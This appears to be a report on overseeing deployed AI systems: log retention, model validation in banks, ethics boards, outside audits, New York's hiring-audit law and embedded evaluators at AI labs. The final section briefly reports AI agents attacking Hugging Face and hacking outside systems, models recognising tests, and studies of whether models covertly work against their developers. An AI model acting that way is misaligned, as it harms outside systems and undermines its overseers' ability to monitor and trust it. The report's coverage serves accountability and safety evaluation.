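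In the first month, clinicians who saw the ratings left only slightly fewer red warnings unresolved than those who did not. Penda reviewed the warnings, found them generally sound and began coaching clinicians to use them. A log of the software's output alone would not have shown that the ratings were making so little difference. But such detailed records also let managers observe patients and staff closely. Penda, for example, told each clinician how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'.

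### How much to keep, and who may see it

The lender's chats may mention illness, divorce or lost jobs, so detailed logs are valuable to investigators and dangerous if they leak. The lender has four main choices:

| Choice | A reasonable setting | What the lender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Delete chats after 90 days, but keep open complaints and 1,000 random chats a month for two years | Most evidence about faults that it discovers late |
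| Redaction | Replace names and account numbers with codes, using the same code for a customer each time | Errors that involve the removed details |
| Aggregation | Give managers weekly totals, without groups of fewer than 20 customers | Early signs of harm to small groups |
| Access | Let readers see only redacted chats, and let two named people unlock the originals, with a record of each use | Some speed in urgent investigations |

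With this retention rule, the lender would hold about 621,000 chats instead of the 4.8 million it would accumulate by keeping everything for two years. But if a fault affected 20 conversations a month, only about two examples from the older 21 months would survive. If a fault went unnoticed for six months, as the one in the laboratory system did, the lender would have deleted most of the evidence from the first three months.

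The lender has to keep the scoring model's records for longer. It can't count how many loans default within 12 months unless it keeps each prediction for at least a year. Regulation B, a US fair-lending rule, generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

The lender should run its automatic checks for wrong dates and leaked account numbers on the original chats, then redact the chats before anyone reads them. Readers can still identify people from redacted chats. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of someone's activity may be enough. For example, a customer who mentions losing her job at the only factory in town is easy to recognise.

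Privacy also makes it harder to report faults to the AI supplier, because the lender may need customers' consent to share their chats. Before sending an example of a fault, an engineer can try to reproduce it with an invented customer. If that works, the supplier can investigate the fault without seeing anyone's personal details.

### What a small organisation should keep

A credit union with 2,000 chatbot conversations a month can't afford the lender's programme. It should start with the checks that catch complete failures. These checks can be very cheap.

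*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed itself. A weekly email lists how many times each one ran. For two of them, the number fell to zero. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, changes to the clinic's technical systems had the same effect, and the team retired the algorithm because an alternative already existed. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing.

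A count of runs can't show whether the results are right, so the credit union should also do the following:

1. Name one person who is responsible for each AI system and can switch it off.
2. Store the version, input and output for every decision that affects a member.
3. Ask on every complaint form whether AI was involved, with "don't know" as an option.
4. Read 50 random conversations a month, which takes about four hours.
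5. Run 50 saved questions after every update and compare the answers with the correct ones.

After setup, this should take about one working day a month. The credit union can postpone AI judges, elaborate drift statistics and monthly comparisons of small groups, whose results would mostly reflect chance.

It could also share the work. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* cites Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology's AI monitoring programme, as an example of what a professional society can offer. Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* describes a pilot in which an English hospital trust used the company's platform to monitor AI tools from other suppliers. This is the company's own account. A customer would still need to check what data such a platform collects. An association of credit unions could run a similar service for its members.

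Even if fifty checked conversations contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 120 conversations a month, so this programme will miss most rare faults. For rare but serious harms, the credit union should limit what the assistant can do, for example by not letting it open members' accounts.

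## Independent checks inside the organisation

So far the lender's data team has built the scoring model, watched its indicators and investigated its alarms, so it is mostly checking its own work. Large organisations often add more checkers under an arrangement called the three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA (2020), set out the current version. The people who deliver a product form the first line and stay responsible for its risks. Specialists in risk or compliance form the second line, which helps and challenges them. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether all of this works. For the scoring model, the arrangement might be:

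| Line | Who | What they do about the scoring model | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data team and loan officers | Run the model, track its indicators and respond to alarms | Head of lending |
| Second | Validation team | Test the model before and after release, and object to uses it can't support | Chief risk officer |
| Third | Internal audit | Check that validation took place, that someone fixed the faults it found and that alarms led to action | Board of directors |

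The IIA concedes that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because they take part in management's decisions. Internal auditors have more protection because the board hires and fires their chief, approves their plan and budget, and can meet the chief without managers present. Auditors should also decline to vouch for anything they were recently responsible for. If the lender's chief auditor helped design the validation process, somebody else has to audit it.

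### Model validation in banks

Banks have the longest experience of checking models this way. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was the standard American text for 15 years. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It divides validation into three parts, which the lender's validation team could apply as follows:

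1. Conceptual soundness. The team reads the design and examines the data. It might confirm the lender's suspicion that the model treats retirement as a loss of income.
2. Outcomes analysis. The team compares predictions with what borrowers later did, using loans that played no part in building the model.
3. Ongoing monitoring. The team checks whether new products, customers or economic conditions have made the model unsuitable, and whether staff have started using it for something else. It can also compare the model's scores with those of a simpler alternative.

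Suppose the outcomes analysis covers a year of loans:

| Borrowers | Number | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 6,480 | 518 | 324 | 0.63 |
| Everyone else | 59,520 | 3,442 | 3,506 | 1.02 |
| Total | 66,000 | 3,960 | 3,830 | 0.97 |

The total would reassure the data team even though the model overestimates the number of defaults among older borrowers by about 60%. The model has therefore probably refused other older applicants who would have repaid.

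SR 11-7 also asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of loans lacks the right incentives. One who can't follow the model's code lacks competence, and one whose report the head of lending can ignore lacks influence.

JPMorgan Chase is an example of how a review can fail. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, the bank adopted a new model for estimating how much one of its trading portfolios might lose in a day, and the estimate fell by about half. The bank's investigation, published in 2013, found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risk look smaller. The model's developer had been under pressure to finish, and the bank's separate review group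 had relied too heavily on test results from the unit it was reviewing. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year because of bad trades, and the model had made the risk harder to see.

### What replaced SR 11-7

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026, with a letter called SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but it asks for less:

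| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally staff who did not develop the model, do not use it and have no stake in the result | No rule about structure; the rigour of the review matters more |
| How often | A review of each model at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Which banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
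| Force | Banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely. The new wording on structure has some merit, since JPMorgan had a separate review group that still approved a faulty model. But a bank in a hurry could now more easily let its developers review one another. The lender would probably be too small for the new guidance even if it were a bank. Keeping the separate validators and the annual review would still be sensible.

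SR 26-2 would cover the lender's scoring model but not its chat assistant, because it excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the exclusion does not exempt them from the risk management that regulators expect of banks in general. In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, *Super Intelligence*, which covers ordinary AI and takes its title from the new name a recent executive order gave to AI.

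The OCC framework (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the system is. A simple agent that can move money may need more independent validation than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks and that the OCC would let them adapt validation to systems whose answers vary or whose suppliers keep updating them. For the lender's assistant, an annual review would be too infrequent, so the validation team should run a shorter one after each update.

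Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reports warnings from risk managers that American authorities are substituting internal auditors for supervisors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. If a favourable audit can keep the regulator away, managers have more reason to pressure the auditor.

### Finding patterns across many decisions

Validators examine a model at intervals, while loan officers see its decisions every day. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for connecting the two. They judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they recommend at least three layers:

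| Layer | What people do | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop single outputs before they cause harm | A loan officer overrules the refusal of a pensioner |
| Systemic | Look for patterns across many outputs, then change the system or the way people use it | An analyst sees that many overruled refusals involve pensions, and has the model retrained |
| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer orders a change after complaints from older applicants |

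The systemic layer matters because individual reviewers can easily miss a fault that is obvious when their cases are combined. Suppose 25 loan officers share the lender's 10,000 monthly applications, and the model wrongly refuses 75 pensioners. Each officer handles 400 applications and sees about three of these refusals. An officer could correct all three without suspecting a common cause, but an analyst who collected the overrides would have 75 similar cases.

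The analyst can do this only if the lender's software records why officers overrule the model. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that people have access to this kind of information, notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. To intervene, people also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a practical option for doing so. An analyst who can prove the fault but has to wait a year for the next retraining has no practical option, unless the lender can send pensioners' applications to loan officers in the meantime.

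The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar and was tried out by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this showed that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. The framework can therefore expose gaps in a plan, but nobody has yet shown that organisations using it cause less harm. According to the paper, people are also bad at watching passively for long periods, and productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI outputs quickly. The lender still needs internal audit to check whether the three layers work in practice.

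### Committees and advisory boards

If the validation team wants to withdraw the scoring model and the head of lending refuses, someone more senior has to decide. An executive committee can act within a day, but some of its members will have sales targets that depend on the model. A board committee can overrule the executives, though it meets less often and relies on them for much of its information. An outside advisory board can usually only advise, publish if its terms allow, and resign.

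Microsoft's Aether committee, made up of senior employees, advised the company's leaders on AI ethics. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, who helped lead it, said that its advice had cost Microsoft significant sales. Lost sales are the right kind of evidence, but he didn't name the customers, so outsiders couldn't check his claim.

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

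Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine board members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project. Axon was also facing wider public criticism, so the resignations may not have been decisive. Axon did later add face recognition to body cameras, which police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing in December 2025. Barry Friedman, who had resigned from the board, told the Associated Press that he was concerned about the lack of public debate and expert vetting.

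OpenAI's safety and security committee has much stronger powers. Under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's risk limits. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company but not on the company's board. When the Associated Press asked him whether the committee had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, he declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential.

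| | Microsoft's Aether committee | Google's council | Axon's ethics board | OpenAI's safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose its members? | Microsoft | Google | Axon | The controlling nonprofit's board |
| What could it see? | Cases that employees brought to it | Nothing, as it never met | Plans that Axon chose to share | Safety information about new models |
| Could it publish? | Not independently | Google planned to publish a summary | Yes | Its proceedings are confidential |
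| Could it stop a system? | No, but it advised people who could | No | No | Yes |
| Had it helped to build the system? | Some members worked on Microsoft's AI | No | No | No |

None of the four passes every test. Axon's board could tell the public that the company had ignored it. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but the public may not know there was one to stop. Formal powers can also fail when people use them. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. For the lender, the best arrangement is probably a board committee that can withdraw a model and must publish how often it does so.

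### Whether an internal check works

Inside checkers can follow up a suspicion the same day, and they know the business. The lender's validators may know that a strange code in the income field, which an outsider could misread, means a pension. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between outside auditors' lack of access and inside auditors' conflicts of interest.

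Those conflicts are often ordinary. A validator may hope to work for the head of lending one day, or may know that next year's budget depends on managers who found this year's review inconvenient. Shared assumptions are harder to notice because they involve no pressure. If a reviewer at Epic had accepted the company's definition of sepsis, the original model would have looked much better than it did to the researchers in Michigan.

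The clearest sign that a check works is that its findings change something. SR 11-7 itself judged validation partly by the actions that followed. The lender's board could ask what happened to each of last year's findings:

| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| The data team changed the model or its data | 14 |
| The lender restricted how staff use the model | 3 |
| The lender delayed or cancelled a release | 1 |
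| The data team only added documentation | 16 |
| Nobody had resolved the finding by its deadline | 6 |
| Total | 40 |

Of the 40 findings, 18 changed a system, its use or its release. If all 40 had led only to extra documentation, the validation team would probably be a formality. A year without a cancelled release is harder to interpret, because developers who take validation seriously may fix faults before the review. The board shouldn't reward validators for the number of findings, or they will report more trivial ones.

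A more direct test is to give the validators an old copy of the model with a serious fault planted in it, such as pensions recorded as zero income. If they miss the fault, they need better methods or more time. If they find it but the head of lending can persuade them to approve the model anyway, they need more protection. The board should also find out what happened to the last few people who delayed a launch, and ask the chief auditor, with no managers present, which finding the managers fought hardest.

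## Outside audits and certificates

A rejected loan applicant has little reason to trust a clean report from the lender's own validators. An outside auditor has no job at the lender to protect, although the lender usually pays for the audit.

### Commissioning an audit

Suppose complaints from pensioners lead the lender's board to commission an outside audit of the scoring model. The work might go as follows:

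1. The board sets a question. "Is the model fair?" is too vague, so the board asks whether the model holds applicants over 60 to a stricter standard than everyone else.
2. The auditor writes down the criterion before seeing any data. The model fails if refused applicants over 60 would have repaid clearly more often than other refused applicants.
3. They choose a period. It covers one full year of decisions, far enough back that every borrower has had at least 12 months to default.
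4. The lender grants access to applications, stored scores and payment records, and lets the auditor interview staff without their managers.
5. The auditor runs the tests. The lender's 540 small random loans from that year show how refused applicants of different ages would have repaid.
6. The auditor reports the findings. Of the 79 borrowers over 60, 71 repaid (90%), compared with 361 of the 461 others (78%). The gap of 12 percentage points has a 95% range of about 4 to 19, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
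7. The lender replies. It can correct factual errors and dispute the reasoning, but the auditor decides on the conclusion. If the lender accepts the finding, it names the person who will fix the model and a deadline.
8. The lender publishes the report and its reply together, removing only personal details and anything that would help an attacker.

The auditor should also compare older and younger applicants with similar scores. The averages could differ even under a single standard if most of the refused older applicants were borderline cases and most of the refused younger ones were not.

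The report would not cover the chat assistant, because the audit question did not include it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, but the warning is sound. A good report lists what the auditor left out.

This example is an audit of results. An audit of the system would examine the model's code and inputs, and might show that the model counts pensions as zero income. An audit of management processes would examine how the lender builds and approves models, and might show that nobody had to test new versions on retired applicants. A lender can follow every procedure and still release an inaccurate model, and staff can get bad results from a sound model if they use it for the wrong product. Diakopoulos (2026) adds in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits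 are a poor way to find effects on society that take a long time to appear.

### What an auditor needs to see

Anyone who can send questions to a system can prove that a failure happens. Suppose a researcher asks the lender's assistant 1,000 questions about interest rates and gets 20 wrong answers. For questions like those, the error rate is probably between 1.3% and 3.1%. Real customers may ask different questions, so the researcher still doesn't know how often they get wrong answers. The researcher also doesn't know whether any customers lost money.

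Diakopoulos notes that records donated by real users are better evidence than results from simulated users. A company can also make its product behave differently for testers. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions when the software detected a test.

Other questions need more access:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
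| Does the assistant ever misstate a rate? | Permission to send it questions |
| How often does it do so to customers? | A random sample of real conversations, with the matching account records |
| Does the scoring model refuse older people who would repay? | Applicants' ages, the model's decisions and repayment records |
| Did anyone know about a fault before release? | Internal documents and interviews with staff |
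| Could someone remove the assistant's safety training by training it further? | The model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training |

Only the AI company can provide the weights of an assistant the lender bought, so the audit rights in the supply contract should include access to the weights.

### ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and bespoke audits

A company that doesn't want to design its own audit can buy a standard one. ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers a company's system for managing AI. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also works on insurance for agents. According to Desai, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a service company's controls over matters such as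 security and privacy.

| | What the assessor examines | How often | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Policies, roles, risk assessments and internal reviews | In full every three years, with yearly visits in between | That any particular model is accurate or fair |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, if the company chooses, privacy and other matters | Usually once a year | That the AI system gives correct answers |
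| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and its safeguards, partly through technical tests | Tests every quarter | How the agent behaves with a particular customer's instructions and data |
| Bespoke audit | Whatever the contract specifies | Once, unless someone commissions another | Anything outside the question, or how the system compares with others |

Buyers should read the scope of a certificate before relying on it. An AI company could hold a genuine ISO certificate that covers one department but not the product it sells. SOC 2 reports come in two types. Type 1 covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date, and Type 2 also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

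The quarterly tests make AIUC-1 more useful for a product that changes often. But if the supplier updates its agent every month, two of every three versions could go untested. The lender might also allow a certified agent to change payment dates, an action the certifier may never have tested.

ACCA, another accountants' body, asks policymakers to address "expectation gaps" about what AI assessments involve and their limits. A borrower who sees a certificate on the lender's website will probably assume that someone has checked the loan decisions, but an ISO assessor doesn't have to check them. The lender would learn more about the scoring model from the bespoke audit. For the assistant, the lender could ask the AI company for an AIUC-1 certificate and a Type 2 report, then run tests with its own instructions and account records.

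### New York City's Local Law 144

The main test of compulsory AI audits is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which took practical effect in July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

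For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The calculation covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. These rows come from an invented example in the city's rules:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
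| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, her group's ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. Partly for this reason, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know, which is 250 in the example.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a large disparity. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of those are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

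The rules also let employers that use the same tool share an audit based on pooled data. For example, ten employers might each have 500 male and 500 female applicants. Nine select half of each group, while the tenth selects half of the men and a quarter of the women. The pooled ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.95, although the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.5.

The law also doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer that published a ratio of 0.4 would have complied with Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other anti-discrimination laws.

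### Why so few employers posted audits

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students looked for evidence of compliance at 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. The study doesn't treat the other employers as lawbreakers, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 had a covered tool, which nobody outside those companies knows:

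| Share of the 391 with a covered tool | Number of employers | Share of those that posted an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 391 | 5% |
| 50% | 196 | 9% |
| 20% | 78 | 23% |
| 5% | 20 | 90% |

These figures assume that all 18 employers that posted audits had to do so. The last row seems unlikely, since the surveys cited in *Null Compliance* suggest that AI is common in recruitment. But many of these uses of AI may fall outside the city's narrow definition. Some employers may also have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it, or sent notices by email.

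Other employers had reasons not to publish their audits. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a poor impact ratio might prefer the fine to publishing evidence that a rejected candidate could use in court. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

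In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post, reports that the department found one problem in audits posted by 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. It also reports that the staff made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line and operators directed only three correctly.

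The department had received two complaints in two years. This low number is weak evidence of compliance, because candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know an employer is using.

Employers' discretion could explain many of the missing audits, but not the potential problems in the posted ones, since the companies that posted them had evidently accepted that the law applied to them. Both explanations are therefore probably partly right, but the available data aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. Determining that would require someone with the power to inspect how employers use their tools.

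The city department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

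With more staff, the department could check posted audits properly and investigate employers that have posted none. The narrow definition of a covered tool comes partly from the department's own rules, so the department could also widen the law's coverage without waiting for the city council.

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, describes eight factors that it considers necessary for effective outside assessment. It first warns that assessors in a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

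New York's law is vulnerable to all three. Auditors can miss a disparity among the top scorers, they don't have to examine disability discrimination, and an employer with a bad record can point to a good pooled result. In the group's view, the law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

### A prototype for outside assurance

Local Law 144 covers only results. Kim and colleagues designed a broader method, which they call assurance because it also covers how an organisation builds and runs a system, and aims to improve it. The assessor:

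1. names the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and those whom the system affects
2. interviews them about seven stages, from the decision to use AI through to monitoring
3. collects data, code, models and documents
4. grades both the process and the outcome for each part of the work, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading"
5. gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements.

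One of the four overall grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is useful because a company that withholds its records gets that grade instead of a vague report.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. At a large private firm, they interviewed four people about a tool for tagging business documents. One said the firm had built it because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI. The builders had not properly consulted the intended users, and the firm never deployed it. At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One future user wanted to know how the model would affect people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

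Staff turnover made both assessments harder. Three teams had worked on the housing tool, and one interviewee struggled to remember decisions made long before. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend starting assessments at the planning stage, when people still remember their reasons and changes cost less.

These trials show that the interviews can reveal problems, but not that the grades are reliable or that the method improves AI systems. The researchers ran both trials themselves, interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and didn't collect data on how the systems performed, so they never fully tested the half of the method that deals with outcomes. Of six experts they consulted, most thought the method was sound, but one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university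 centre that helped to fund the work.

### When the audited company pays

Small audit firms have the strongest reason to be lenient with a paying client. An auditor with ten equally valuable clients loses a tenth of its income if one leaves over a harsh report. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small enough to depend on the companies they assess.

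New York's rules disqualify auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's supplier or has a financial interest in either. An employer can still choose and pay its auditor, and could offer the auditor a job once the audit ends.

Standards for evaluators of the most advanced AI models face similar difficulties. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out payment that depends on the findings, but Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the hope of future access can also influence an evaluator.

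The proposed remedies address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | A recognised body checks auditors' skills and methods, and can strike them off | Accredited auditors still want clients to hire them again |
| Disclosure | The auditor publishes its fee, its other work for the client and the limits of the audit | Readers may not know how much a conflict matters |
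| Rotation | The client has to change auditors every few years | Each new auditor needs time to understand the system |
| Assignment by a third party | A public or industry body chooses the auditor and pays from a common fund | Someone has to run the fund and find enough competent auditors |
| Liability | People who relied on a negligent report can sue the auditor | Auditors may avoid risky clients or promise less in their reports |

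Accreditation is most developed for ISO/IEC 42001, because national accreditation bodies already check the firms that issue management-system certificates. For other kinds of AI assessment, assessors have few agreed standards to meet. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

The best evidence for having a third party assign auditors comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely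 that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement about an AI system. New York could still try something similar by assigning auditors at random from an approved list, collecting the fees itself and rechecking a sample of the results.

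### Why a yearly audit can't replace monitoring

Even an excellent auditor who tests a system once a year will find most faults late. Suppose that at a random point in the year the assistant develops the payment-date fault described earlier, which costs about $300 a day. If nobody else is looking, the fault will run for six months on average before the next audit and cost about $55,000. With quarterly tests, it would run for about six weeks and cost about $14,000. The lender's daily checks would usually catch it within two days.

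A yearly test may miss a temporary fault. A fault that lasts 30 days has only about an 8% chance of being present on the test day. An auditor who examines the whole year's records could still find it, but only if the lender kept the chat logs and account records. By then, customers would already have paid their late fees.

Auditors can do more by checking the monitoring itself. They might choose 20 of last year's alarms at random and ask for proof of what staff did about each one. They could also recalculate the error rate for a few days on which no alarm sounded, in case the software that compares dates had stopped working.

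## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, some of the largest AI developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies for weeks or months, instead of testing finished products from outside. These embedded evaluators examine the most capable general-purpose models, like the one behind the lender's chat assistant. The lender can't inspect that model, so it depends on what the evaluators can see and may publish.

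### Why companies let outsiders in

Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported tests of early versions since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 covered risks including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, explains why such tests are not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst harm could happen then. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested.

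The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 strengthened this argument. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow its progress in AI capabilities. He proposed embedded evaluators to verify that companies were slowing down. The same month, Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

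Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help attackers or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore shows the information to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this access lets evaluators observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees. They can therefore check both how the model behaves and whether the company keeps its safety promises.

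### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the attack covered about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, or about $300 per transcript if all the credits went to reading them. One person spending an hour on each transcript would have needed about eight months, so METR relied on AI agents to read them, despite the weaknesses they share with other AI judges.

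Transcripts of agents' actions don't show what managers knew. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An investigator would need internal documents and interviews to check that report.

METR published an outline of such investigations on July 28. According to METR's *Updates*, the outline covers the questions an outside investigation should answer, the access it might need and how to share the findings. METR's president described the incident to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, in written testimony published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). Such an investigation starts from a known event, whereas embedded evaluators can also look for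 problems nobody has reported.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. The members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

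A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information or delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

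| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
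| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
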